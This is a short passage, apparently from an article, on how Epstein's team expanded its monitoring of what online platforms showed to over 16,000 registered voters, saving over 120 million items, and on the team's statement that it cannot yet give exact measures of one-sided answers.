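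Epstein's team has since expanded the monitoring. By March 2025 it was collecting what online platforms showed to more than 16,000 registered voters across all 50 states, and had saved over 120 million items. Data on that scale could show how often voters get answers that lean the same way, but the team writes in the 2025 paper that it cannot yet give exact measures.
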